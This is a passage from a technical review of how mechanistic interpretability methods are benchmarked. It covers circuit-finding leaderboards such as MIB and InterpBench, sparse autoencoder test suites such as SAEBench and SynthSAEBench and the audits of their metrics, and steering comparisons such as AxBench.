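EAP-IG did best overall at finding circuits. Mueller and colleagues also tested exact activation patching, which measures the effect of each connection instead of estimating it. Despite being exact, it did well on the Mary task in GPT-2 (CMD of 0.02) but poorly in Qwen-2.5 (0.49). They suggest this is because it was so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, and because it tests connections one at a time, which may not predict what happens when many change together.

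MIB has a second track, for methods that locate a variable instead of a circuit. When a person adds 17 and 25, for example, the ones digits make 12 and they carry a 1. An entrant proposes which features of Llama's activations hold this carried digit. The test overwrites those features with the values they take when the model adds 30 and 47, which has no carry. If the proposal is right, the model should answer 32 instead of 42.

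Distributed alignment search, which learns directions in the activations from examples of how the variable should behave, usually performed best. Features from SAEs did no better than neurons, the individual numbers in the model's activations. Mueller and colleagues published 16 comparisons of the two, averaged over layers. Neurons scored higher in 14, tied in one, and lost the other by one point. All the SAEs came from two public collections, so better SAEs might score higher, but these were the ones researchers were using.

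The variable track assumes that the model actually uses the proposed variable. For the carried digit, every method performed at chance level in Gemma-2. The methods may have failed to find the variable, or Gemma-2 may add numbers in some other way, and the score would be the same in either case. In a planted network, researchers would know which explanation was right because they would already know how the network adds.

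Arad and colleagues ran a competition on this benchmark, and eight of the ten methods entered were for finding circuits. One team combined the importance scores of several existing methods. Another discarded connections whose estimated effect changed sign between samples of the data, and a third scored whole paths from input to output. All three improved on earlier results on at least part of the benchmark. The only team in the variable track also made substantial gains, using methods that allowed nonlinear relations between features and variables.

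The best circuit-finding method depended on the metric. For the Mary task in GPT-2, the combined method had a higher CPR than EAP-IG (2.43 against 1.85), but both had a CMD of 0.03. For the color questions in Llama-3.1 8B, the method that discarded unstable connections did better than EAP-IG on CPR (1.22 against 1.05) but much worse on CMD (0.45 against 0.14, where lower is better). The combined method has results for only three of the 11 model-task pairs, so its overall rank is unknown.

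Some of the gaps are also too small to trust. The private test for the color questions has 50 items. One version of EAP had a CMD of 0.18 for Llama-3.1 8B in the original MIB results but 0.09 on the private test, with no change to the method. On the Mary task in GPT-2, the best methods all score 0.02 or 0.03, which leaves almost no room to show progress.

### Faithful circuits that behave worse

A leaderboard based on faithfulness is useful only if the more faithful of two circuits is usually the better one. Geng, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) on pairs of circuits of equal size. They ran four circuit-finding methods 30 times each on four tasks, including the Mary task, in ordinary language models.

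They gave each circuit two scores. Faithfulness measured how closely the circuit's output probabilities matched the whole network's on 100 prompts. Behavioral agreement measured how often the circuit gave the same answer as the whole network on 100 other prompts. For one task, completing a range of years, they counted valid answers instead. They considered a pair of circuits misranked if the one with lower agreement had higher faithfulness.

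| Method that found the circuits | Misranked pairs | Average loss of agreement in those pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Edge subnetwork probing | 13.2% | 1.96 points |
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.82 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.87 points |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.10 points |

The losses are small. On 100 prompts, one point is about one prompt, so many of these pairs were nearly tied. Chance differences between the two sets of prompts would put some of them in the wrong order even if faithfulness were a perfect guide. The table shows that faithfulness is a poor way to choose between similar circuits, but not that choosing by faithfulness often means taking a bad circuit over a good one.

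In a separate experiment, Geng and colleagues edited the published circuit for the task with years and measured faithfulness using zeros instead of values from other prompts. Faithfulness then misranked 53.4% of the pairs, with an average loss of 25.5 points, far larger than with values from other prompts. The design partly explains this result, because they still measured agreement with values from other prompts. But it means that researchers who use zeros may choose very different circuits than researchers who use other prompts.

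Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to what they call context distortion. The components in a circuit normally receive signals from the rest of the network, and a test that overwrites those signals gives them unfamiliar inputs. A circuit may score well because it still works with the replacements, even if it explains the network less well. To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs in which the error persisted on new prompts and amounted to at least half a point. They left both circuits unchanged and restored some of the intact network's signals around them. This reversed the ranking in 96 of the 100 cases. In 60, restoring about 5% of the groups of signals was enough.

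Geng and colleagues tried up to 50 sets of signals per pair, which made a reversal easier to find, but each reversal had to hold on new prompts too. The restored signals could also have supplied information that the circuit should have computed itself. They therefore present this as a diagnosis, not as a new score.

Their own standard also depends on an intervention, because to measure agreement they had to run each circuit with the rest of the network overwritten. As they acknowledge, a circuit can match the network's answers without being its real mechanism. The study therefore shows that two imperfect scores conflict, and gives good reasons to prefer agreement when they do.

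In nine of the ten InterpBench networks they tested, the circuits that EAP-IG found had higher average agreement than the planted circuit of the same size, by up to 2.5 points, so choosing by agreement alone would have meant rejecting the correct circuit. In the tenth network, the two had equal agreement.

The planted answer changes depending on whether researchers express it as components or connections. InterpBench specifies circuits mainly by their components, but Geng and colleagues needed lists of connections. In one network, the 30 listed connections grew to 587 when they included every connection leaving the components. Many of the extra connections may do little, and EAP-IG could have chosen a better set of 587.

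### Several circuits for one behavior

More than one explanation may get a perfect score, as Méloux and colleagues found with their XOR networks. The problem affects both of MIB's tracks, since Méloux and colleagues tried the strategy behind each. The circuit track starts by locating components and leaves interpreting them for later, while the variable track starts with a proposed algorithm and looks for it in the network.

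Méloux and colleagues do not object to multiple explanations in general, since scientists often describe the same thing at different levels of detail or for different purposes, and those descriptions can all be true. But the explanations counted in their study conflicted even though they had the same purpose and level of detail.

In ordinary language models, the circuits researchers find also depend heavily on the researchers' choices. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for six tasks in five models. They checked whether the same parts recur across examples of a task, and whether a task's circuit matters more for that task than for others.

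When the units were attention heads and whole MLP layers, a typical example shared 88.6% of its circuit with the circuit for the task as a whole. But removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 points more than removing another task's circuit did. When the units were individual neurons, the circuits were much more specific to a task, but a typical example shared only 3.9% of its circuit with the task's.

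These figures are for circuits found with EAP-IG. Li and Subramani also used relevance patching, a related method that traces importance backward through the layers by different rules. The overlap of two circuits is the number of parts they share divided by the number that appear in either. The two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.23 on average, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56, so the choice of method affected the circuit more than the choice of task did. In the two Gemma models, over 90% of the parts in EAP-IG's circuits were MLP layers, which probably matter for nearly everything the models do.

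Faithfulness doesn't show whether a circuit is specific to a task, because a circuit made of generally important parts can also reproduce the task well. A leaderboard could add a specificity score, but someone would have to choose the comparison tasks, and closely related tasks should share some parts.

Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, found a simpler source of false agreement. They trained transformers to choose the next step in short logical proofs, then asked whether an ordinary version and a version with 75% of its weights fixed at zero used the same circuit. The top ten attention heads in each overlapped heavily. However, many heads had equal scores, and the overlap fell sharply when Sheng and Fu broke these ties at random instead of by a fixed rule. When they compared groups of connections instead of heads, the overlap was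 low, and sometimes close to chance.

Some findings were more robust. Networks that had learned to combine proof rules used components that didn't appear in the circuits for the single rules. In the versions with many weights at zero, removing these components reduced accuracy on combined proofs but mostly left the single rules intact. This supports the claim that the components help combine rules, even though the exact list of components depends on the extraction method.

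### Do results on planted circuits carry over?

If planted circuits are a good guide, the methods that recover them best should also do best on ordinary networks. MIB has the data for a rough check, because Mueller and colleagues also trained a network with a planted circuit for the Mary task. Ten methods have an AUROC on that network and a CMD on the same task in GPT-2 and Qwen-2.5:

| Method | Planted circuit, AUROC (higher is better) | GPT-2, CMD (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5, CMD (lower is better) |
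|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, varying activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| EAP, average replacement values | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| EAP, optimized replacement values | 0.77 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Learned mask | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| EAP, values from variants | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| EAP-IG, varying inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.62 |
| Attribution patching of whole components, with averaged gradients | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
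| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Exact activation patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

With the random scores excluded, the correlation between a method's rank on the planted circuit and its rank on Qwen-2.5 is about 0.62. For GPT-2 it is about −0.08, so rank on the planted circuit did not predict rank on GPT-2. This is in large part because exact activation patching came last on the planted circuit and first on GPT-2. Without it, the correlation for GPT-2 rises to about 0.29. These figures are imprecise because there are only ten methods, and several are variants of one another. But one variant of EAP-IG came first or joint second on all three networks, which is mildly encouraging.

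The comparison between the planted network and the ordinary ones changes both the network and the score. Calculating CMD on the planted network as well would help. If the methods with the best AUROC also had the best CMD there, CMD would track the true circuit in at least one case where people can check. If they didn't, a good CMD on GPT-2 would be weak evidence that a method had found the real mechanism.

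Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, tested a measure that estimates whether two networks use the same algorithm, without identifying the algorithm. They applied it first to networks with planted algorithms and then to ordinary ones. For the first test, they wrote six programs that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, four by sorting and two by counting. They then made 100 networks for each program using the training method from InterpBench. The measure runs from 0 to 1, and it was high for networks that shared a program. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs.

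They then applied it to the Mary task in two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, which earlier researchers had found to use different circuits. The measure averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. This fits the earlier findings, but the families also differ in their training data and design, so a measure that detected only those differences might give the same result. Comparing two models from the same family that solve a task in different ways would be a harder test.

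Gupta and colleagues suggest training one network to contain many circuits. This would make planted networks more realistic, because their components would share work as a language model's do. If methods ranked the same on these networks as on single-circuit ones, it would be more reasonable to expect the same ranking in GPT-2, but if the ranking kept changing as the networks became more realistic, results on the small ones would be a poor guide.

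Researchers could also test the methods on narrow facts about ordinary networks. He and colleagues verified by direct intervention that small sets of attention heads carry the answer on the Mary task. A method that does well on planted circuits should rank those heads near the top without using that result. This test would cover only a few heads and one kind of claim, and it would depend on the definition of "carrying the answer". But the answer key would come from an ordinary network, and researchers would have fixed it before trying any method.

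## Benchmark suites for sparse autoencoders

A circuit consists of parts that a network already has, such as attention heads. An SAE creates new features, so researchers have to check whether those features are any good before building explanations from them. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) is now the standard suite of tests for this. In 2026, researchers including one of the suite's creators began to evaluate the tests themselves.

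### What training rewards

In an SAE, the encoder computes the sparse list z from the activations h, and the decoder computes the rebuilt version ĥ:

z = ReLU(W_E h + b_E)

ĥ = W_D z + b_D.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each SAE feature has its own column of W_D, a direction that the decoder adds to ĥ in proportion to the feature's value in z. Training adjusts the weights W and offsets b to reduce the reconstruction error ‖h − ĥ‖² plus the sparsity penalty λ‖z‖₁, while keeping every column of W_D at length 1. Some newer designs, such as TopK, drop the penalty and keep only the k largest entries of z.

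This objective suggests two scores. Explained variance is

1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the mean activation. It equals 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for an SAE that does no better than always guessing the mean. The other score, L0, is the average number of nonzero entries in z. For years researchers judged a new SAE design mainly by its explained variance at a given L0.

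An SAE can do well on both scores with the wrong features. Suppose that a model represents "animal" as the direction (1, 0) and adds (0, 1) when the animal is a dog. A text about a cat then gives h = (1, 0), and a text about a dog gives h = (1, 1). Compare two SAEs:

| | Directions of its two features | Features active for the dog | Penalty for the dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE A | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 2 | 2λ |
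| SAE B | (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) | 1 | 1.41λ |

A and B both reconstruct every activation perfectly and represent the cat identically. B has the lower training loss for any positive λ, although A has the model's own directions. B's "animal" feature doesn't activate on dogs, so a researcher relying on it would conclude that the model doesn't represent dogs as animals. Researchers call this feature absorption. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives it as a general rule that no feature in an optimal SAE activates only when another is active. This rule excludes many natural concepts in language, where one concept often implies another, as "dog" implies "animal".

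Other failures don't show up in the scores either. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that reconstruction alone can't separate two of the model's features if they always occur together. Karvonen and colleagues give an extreme case, an SAE of unlimited size with a separate feature for every possible activation. It would have perfect reconstruction and an L0 of 1 but would explain nothing. Explained variance and L0 also depend only on h and z, so they can't show which directions the rest of the model uses.

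### Eight scores in SAEBench

SAEBench adds tests that use labeled concepts, interventions or a language model as judge.

| Test | What researchers compute | What a good score is meant to show |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the model predicts the next word when ĥ replaces h | The SAE keeps what the model needs |
| Automated interpretability | How well a language model can predict which passages activate a feature, using a description that it wrote from examples | People can understand the feature |
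| Sparse probing | Accuracy of a simple classifier for a concept, such as positive sentiment, that sees only one, two or five SAE features | One feature stands for one concept |
| RAVEL | Whether copying feature values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" leads the model to place Paris in Japan but still give French as its language | Different facts have different features |
| Absorption | How often the main feature for a first letter misses words with that letter while other features compensate (lower is better) | General concepts have no arbitrary gaps |
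| Unlearning | Loss of accuracy on biology questions, but not on other subjects, after researchers force biology features to negative values | The SAE can help remove chosen knowledge |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | How much of a classifier's bias disappears when researchers set a few features to zero | A few features contain the whole unwanted concept |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | How much more damage zeroing one concept's features does to that concept's classifier than to others | Different concepts have separate features |

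Loss recovered has the formula

(H* − H₀) / (H − H₀),

where H is the model's usual prediction error, H* is its error with the SAE's reconstruction in place, and H₀ is its error when zeros replace the activations. If these are 2.0, 2.5 and 12.0, the score is 0.95. Zeros do so much damage that an SAE can noticeably harm the model's predictions and still score close to 1.

For SCR, researchers train a classifier on biased examples, such as texts in which all the doctors are men and all the nurses are women, so it learns to use gender to predict profession. They then zero the SAE features most closely tied to gender and measure how much better the classifier identifies professions. TPP needs no biased data. If zeroing the "nurse" features lowers the accuracy of the nurse classifier by 30 points and that of the other classifiers by 4 points on average, the score is 0.26.

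Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 SAEs on two language models, Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M. The SAEs had about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 features, and their L0 ranged from 20 to 1,000. The main result was that, at the usual sparsities, Matryoshka SAEs were slightly worse than their rivals at reconstruction but best on absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP. Matryoshka training requires the first part of the feature list to reconstruct the activations without the rest, which pushes general concepts toward the front of the list and discourages absorption.

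The scores also often conflicted in other ways. Larger SAEs did better on loss recovered and automated interpretability, but most designs did worse on absorption and SCR as they grew. A low L0 often helped interpretability, while RAVEL and TPP scores were best at an L0 above 400, far higher than researchers normally use. The oldest design was the worst at reconstruction, yet at high L0 it had the best sparse probing score with a single feature. On Pythia-160M, the Matryoshka advantage on SCR disappeared, possibly because such a small model represents professions and genders poorly.

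Karvonen and colleagues conclude that gains on the usual proxy metrics do not reliably improve practical performance. Their evidence is narrower than that conclusion, since unlearning is the only one of the eight tests that resembles a practical job, and Gemma-2-2B had enough knowledge for only one of the available unlearning test sets. The results mostly show that reconstruction poorly predicts other laboratory scores. Other studies support the broader claim. MIB found that SAE features did no better than single neurons, and in other comparisons simpler methods beat SAEs at steering and classification.

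Karvonen and colleagues also advise against combining the eight scores into one, because the weights would be arbitrary and users have different priorities. SAEBench therefore gives researchers a common set of tests but no overall ranking of autoencoders.

### A synthetic model with known features

Nobody knows the true features of Gemma-2-2B, so nobody can check whether a better score there means better features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, replaced the language model with a program that generates artificial activations from 16,384 features of their choosing. Each feature is a random direction in a space of 768 dimensions. The program produces an activation as follows:

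1. Decide which features are active. Some are active up to 40% of the time and others as rarely as once in 2,000 samples, and some tend to occur together.
2. Apply a hierarchy to 10,880 of the features, which form 128 family trees. A feature can be active only if its parent is, and at most one child of each parent can be active, since an animal can't be both a dog and a bird.
3. Give each active feature a strength.
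4. Add up the active directions, multiplied by their strengths, and add a constant offset.

About 34 features are active at once. An SAE receives only the sums of their directions and has to recover the individual directions. The recommended SAE size is 4,096 features, fewer than the benchmark's model has, because SAEs for language models probably also have fewer features than the models themselves.

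Two scores then compare the SAE's features with the known features. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each SAE feature with a different known feature and averages the cosine similarity of the pairs, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The F1 score combines precision and recall to measure whether SAE features are active at the right times.

Matryoshka SAEs had the best MCC and F1 in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's tests despite poor reconstruction, the same pattern as in SAEBench. Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstructed the activations well without learning the known features, by using the small overlaps between 16,384 directions in a 768-dimensional space.

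### Auditing the metrics

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) uses the synthetic model to check the metrics in SAEBench. Chanin helped create both SAEBench and the synthetic benchmark, so he has no obvious reason to be biased against SAEBench, but he is also judging it against ground truth he helped define. He examined TPP, SCR, RAVEL, automated interpretability and two versions of sparse probing. The newer version, sae-probes, fits the classifiers more carefully and uses 113 datasets instead of five.

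He first ran each metric five times on the same public SAE for Gemma-2-2B, changing only the random seed. If the scores have standard deviation s, two single runs must differ by about 3.93s for the difference to be reliable at the 95% level. For TPP with 50 features set to zero, the average score was 0.094 and the smallest reliable difference was 0.083, so one SAE would have to score nearly twice as high as another for a single run of each to show a reliable difference. Karvonen and colleagues had required every metric to be deterministic, but fixing the seed only hides this variation.

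For the second test, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on the synthetic activations and checked whether the metrics ranked them in the same order as MCC or F1. He also built a perfect SAE containing the first 4,096 known features. RAVEL and automated interpretability need real text, so he couldn't test them this way.

Chanin's third test followed SAEs through training on Gemma-2-2B. A useful metric should normally rise as training continues, and its scores should differ more between SAEs than between training runs. He trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE that differed in one setting, using three random seeds for each.

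| Metric | Average score | Smallest reliable difference | Rank correlation with MCC | Separated the four versions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, one feature | 0.763 | 0.004 | not tested separately | yes |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.004 | not testable | yes |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 | not testable | no |
| Original sparse probing, one feature | 0.722 | 0.035 | +0.48 to +0.70 | no |
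| SCR, 10 features set to zero | 0.174 | 0.031 | +0.65 | no |
| SCR, 500 features set to zero | 0.351 | 0.086 | −0.64 | no |
| TPP, 500 features set to zero | 0.345 | 0.039 | +0.60 | no |

Chanin recommends that researchers stop using SCR and TPP. With 500 features set to zero, both scores fell during training, which would mean that an SAE gets worse as it learns. At the standard setting of 10 features, TPP had almost no correlation with MCC (−0.03), but the correlation was +0.42 on features the SAEs were too small to be expected to learn. SCR ranked the perfect SAE below 11 of the 35 trained ones.

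Karvonen and colleagues emphasized SCR at 20 features, not 500, and at 10 features its correlation with MCC was +0.65, as good as that of sparse probing. But at 10 features SCR still fell during training for two of four SAEs, and its correlation with MCC ranged from +0.90 to −0.10 when Chanin altered the synthetic model. Part of that range is noise, because he evaluated each altered model with one seed. SCR also ranks a perfect SAE below imperfect ones, which makes it hard to defend at any setting.

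The remaining metrics also have problems. On the synthetic data, sparse probing with 16 features gave nearly every trained SAE an accuracy above 0.99 for single known features, even though their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Only seven of the 34 scores in the comparison of Matryoshka versions distinguished the versions with confidence: four reconstruction measures, two settings of sae-probes, and RAVEL. On several others, including some settings of SCR and TPP, the best version was different for each of the three training seeds. Rankings from different metrics correlated moderately when the SAEs were very different (0.44 on average) but hardly at all when they were similar (0.08), as they are in most papers on SAE design.

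This weakens part of the evidence from SAEBench, because the Matryoshka result rested partly on SCR and TPP. The result also appeared on absorption, RAVEL and sparse probing. Chanin's work on training and discrimination used one language model, and three seeds give only rough estimates of how much variation comes from each source.

### Partly random SAEs

Explanations can look convincing without depending on anything a network learned. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues examined saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered most to an image classifier. When they replaced the classifier's trained weights with random ones, some kinds of map barely changed.

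In a similar test, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* trained SAEs on Pythia models with random weights. In many settings, their scores for automated interpretability and reconstruction were close to those for trained models. A random network still passes on information about which words it received, so some of these SAE features may reflect real patterns in text, but even then a high score doesn't show that the model learned anything.

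Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomized the SAE instead of the model. They trained ordinary SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B alongside three restricted kinds:

- Frozen decoder: the decoder directions stay at their random starting values, while the encoder learns.
- Soft-frozen decoder: each decoder direction can move, but its cosine similarity with its random starting direction must stay at 0.8 or above.
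- Frozen encoder: the encoder weights stay random, so chance largely determines which texts activate each feature. The thresholds and the decoder learn.

If the metrics detected good features, ordinary SAEs should have scored much higher than the restricted ones. In the paper's main comparison, the restricted SAEs scored 0.87 on automated interpretability against 0.90 for ordinary SAEs, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on RAVEL, which Korznikov and colleagues call causal editing. They conclude that high scores on these metrics don't prove that an SAE has found meaningful features.

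*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* also tests whether SAEs recover known features, using 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions with about 20 active at once. When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, but the other three designs recovered almost none. BatchTopK, a variant that lets the number of active features differ between inputs, recovered three. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, TopK recovered 43% and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them common ones. Yet the other three designs still explained about 71% of the variance, which researchers would ordinarily consider fairly good.

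### Are the random baselines fair?

The three comparisons of metrics don't all involve the same restricted SAE. Averages over three seeds for BatchTopK on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B show the difference:

| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing, one feature | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
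| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

No single restricted SAE matches the trained one on every metric. The SAE with a frozen decoder scores 0.69 on sparse probing but does badly on RAVEL, while the one with a soft-frozen decoder scores 0.73 on RAVEL but does worse on probing. Across all models and layers, trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on RAVEL.

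Each restricted SAE also learns a lot. Sparse probing uses only the values in z, which the encoder produces, and an SAE with a frozen decoder still has a trained encoder. The SAE with a frozen encoder is therefore the more relevant baseline for probing. It scored 0.638, which is 0.083 below the trained SAE and about what Karvonen and colleagues got by probing single entries of the model's raw activations (0.65). Automated interpretability also depends on when features are active, and only about 30% of the frozen-encoder SAE's features scored above 0.7 on it, whereas the trained SAE averaged 0.90. Training the encoder clearly helped on both metrics.

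The soft-frozen decoder is less random than it sounds. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any given true feature lying within the permitted range of a random starting direction is practically zero. But a decoder direction can keep a similarity of 0.8 with its starting direction and still reach 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that start, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so 0.6 is a large step toward a real feature. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum similarity to 0.95, which allows only 0.31 with a perpendicular direction, the RAVEL score fell to 0.681. That is still close to the trained SAE's 0.720, so this freedom to move explains only part of the result.

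Some of the close scores on RAVEL are weak evidence about training because the metric hardly varied. RAVEL averages two measures, whether the edit changed the intended fact and whether it left other facts alone, so an edit that changes nothing should score about 0.5. On layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, every SAE scored between 0.49 and 0.52. On Llama-3-8B, one restricted SAE had zero explained variance and probing accuracy at chance, but scored 0.485 against 0.527 for its trained counterpart. These results support Korznikov and colleagues' criticism of the metric more than they support the idea that random SAEs are nearly as good as trained ones.

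The sparse probing scores, 0.692 and 0.721, also differ by 0.029, which is less than the 0.035 that Chanin found is needed to tell two single runs apart on that metric. Korznikov and colleagues used three seeds, which reduces the noise, but the test might still be too noisy to detect a real benefit of training. The newer sae-probes would be a better choice for repeating the comparison.

An SAE may represent a concept with several features together, so Korznikov and colleagues also let the classifier use five features. Trained SAEs still led the best restricted ones by only 3.0 to 7.9%. Korznikov and colleagues consider the single-feature results most important because researchers usually label and steer with single features.

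Other metrics can separate trained SAEs from random ones. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compared trained SAEs with an untrained SAE and with random activations, using two sets of labeled images and CLIP, a model that relates images to text. Scores based on matching features to the labels were much lower for both controls, and one of them, TAPAScore, fell almost to zero. An older score, MS, barely changed, and another, CKNNA, was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones. An entirely untrained SAE is easier to distinguish from a trained one than the half-trained SAEs of Korznikov and colleagues are, and the successful metrics have not yet been tested on those.

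Korznikov and colleagues rightly present their results as a criticism of evaluation, not of SAEs. The experiments show that a good score on these metrics is weak evidence of good features, but some SAE features could still be good.

### Do synthetic features resemble real ones?

Both synthetic tests assume that a model's features are fixed directions that add together. If real features are more complicated, an SAE could do well on synthetic data and fail on a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso accept this and describe their benchmark as a minimum requirement, since SAEs that fail when the assumption they were designed around holds are unlikely to work elsewhere. Gupta and colleagues defended planted circuits similarly.

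Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also argue that their artificial activations are realistic. The activations reproduce several patterns seen with language models, including the strong performance of Matryoshka SAEs and the near tie between two leading designs, BatchTopK and JumpReLU. They estimate that the features overlap about as much as a billion features would in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B. This evidence helps, but different sets of features could produce the same patterns, and researchers chose the hierarchy and correlations because they already suspected that these cause problems for SAEs.

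Korznikov and colleagues' features are less realistic, since each is active independently of the others. They reply that correlations would only make recovery harder. Their data also has many more active features relative to the number of dimensions, at 20% compared with about 4% in SynthSAEBench. Recovery was still possible, since TopK recovered the features when all were equally common. But TopK lost its advantage on Gemma-2-2B, where restricted versions again came close to the fully trained one, so a ranking from the synthetic data would have been misleading.

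Two teams have also reached opposite rankings on the same synthetic model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found Matryoshka SAEs best at recovering the features of SynthSAEBench. Korznikov and colleagues trained four designs on it with their own settings and found Matryoshka worst, with an average similarity of 0.375 to the known features at an L0 of 100, compared with 0.489 for BatchTopK and 0.825 for TopK. Their score was slightly different because it doesn't require each SAE feature to match a different known feature, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's main comparison didn't include plain TopK. Even so, the teams ranked the designs they both tested differently, although the true features were known. RobustBench can avoid this problem because it ranks finished classifiers, whereas a ranking of SAE designs also depends on how well each team trains them.

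### Earning agreement

A suite that researchers could reasonably accept would have to pass several tests that SAEBench has failed or never faced:

1. A perfect SAE should get the highest score wherever researchers know the features. SCR fails this, and nobody can yet apply it to RAVEL or automated interpretability.
2. Trained SAEs should beat SAEs in which the part that the metric examines is random, by more than the variation between seeds. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* recommends reporting every stability score next to the value for random directions. In some short training runs, reconstruction seemed to have stopped improving while the similarity between SAEs from different seeds was within 1.5% of that random value.
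3. SAEs trained from different seeds should find mostly the same features. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls this a "bare minimum" for uses such as oversight. Chanin cites an earlier study in which only about 30% of features recurred, and *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) finds that good functional scores don't guarantee reproducible features.
4. Rankings should stay the same when another team trains the SAEs, and when researchers change settings that shouldn't matter, such as how many features they set to zero.
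5. Higher scores should predict better results on practical tasks that played no part in designing the suite.

The first four are achievable, and sae-probes shows that more datasets and better statistics can make a metric much less noisy. Some researchers already work this way. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports results on 113 probing tasks and RAVEL, each averaged over five training seeds. But *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, also from October 2026, still includes SCR and TPP. *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) describes a "weak consensus about which benchmarks to use".

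Sparse probing is the most dependable of these metrics, but it tests whether SAE features match concepts that people have already labeled. Anyone with those labels can train an ordinary classifier without an SAE. Google DeepMind's team valued SAEs mainly for revealing things the team hadn't thought to look for, and a test based on labeled concepts can't measure that.

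## Judging interpretability by its usefulness on practical tasks

A downstream test gives an interpretability method a practical task whose result anyone can check, such as making a model write about baseball or finding a flaw that someone hid in it. Researchers then compare its result with that of the best method that doesn't use interpretability. In most tests published since 2025, the non-interpretability method did as well or better. Interpretability methods have looked most useful when people were exploring a model or a dataset and didn't yet know what to look for.

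### What makes a comparison fair

The hardest part of a downstream test to get right is the baseline, because researchers who hope their own method will win tend to work harder on it than on the baseline. *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, a post about a project that compared SAEs with ordinary classifiers, reports that the researchers kept finding promising gains for SAEs, but the gains kept disappearing once they looked hard for a strong baseline.

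Interpretability methods and their baselines should also have the same data and access, but they need different inputs. An SAE learns from unlabeled text before anyone has decided which concept matters. An ordinary classifier needs labeled examples of the concept, while prompting needs only the concept's name and a model that follows instructions. Prompting belongs in the comparison, although Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) note in *Steering LLMs?* that it can seem an unfair rival because developers train chat models to obey prompts. Anyone with a practical task would take advantage of that training.

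The choice of task also matters. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked for a task with an objective result that people outside interpretability cared about, and on which SAEs might have an advantage. Failure on such a task is more informative than failure on a random one, because the researchers had expected to succeed.

### Steering and detecting concepts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested methods on two tasks. In concept detection, a method must recognize whether a passage expresses a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. In steering, it must make the model work that concept into its answer to an unrelated instruction. The tests used 500 concepts at each of two layers in both Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, drawn from a public list of automatically generated labels for SAE features.

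Each concept has a set of 144 training examples, made up of passages that a language model wrote to express the concept and passages that don't express it. The detection test also includes harder examples, which use a related word in a different sense. The measure is again AUROC, calculated over passages instead of connections.

For steering, a language model grades each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it includes the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades,

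3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency).

An answer with grades of 1, 2 and 2 scores 1.5, and a zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero. A method therefore can't score well by producing gibberish that contains the concept.

Difference-in-means, one of the simplest methods, finds a direction w by subtracting the average activation on passages without the concept from the average on passages with it. It detects the concept in a new passage by measuring how far the activations h point along w, and steers the model by replacing h with h + αw. With every method of this kind, a larger α made the model follow its instruction less well.

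| Method | What it needs | Detection, AUROC | Steering, 0 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The concept's name | 0.929 | 0.894 |
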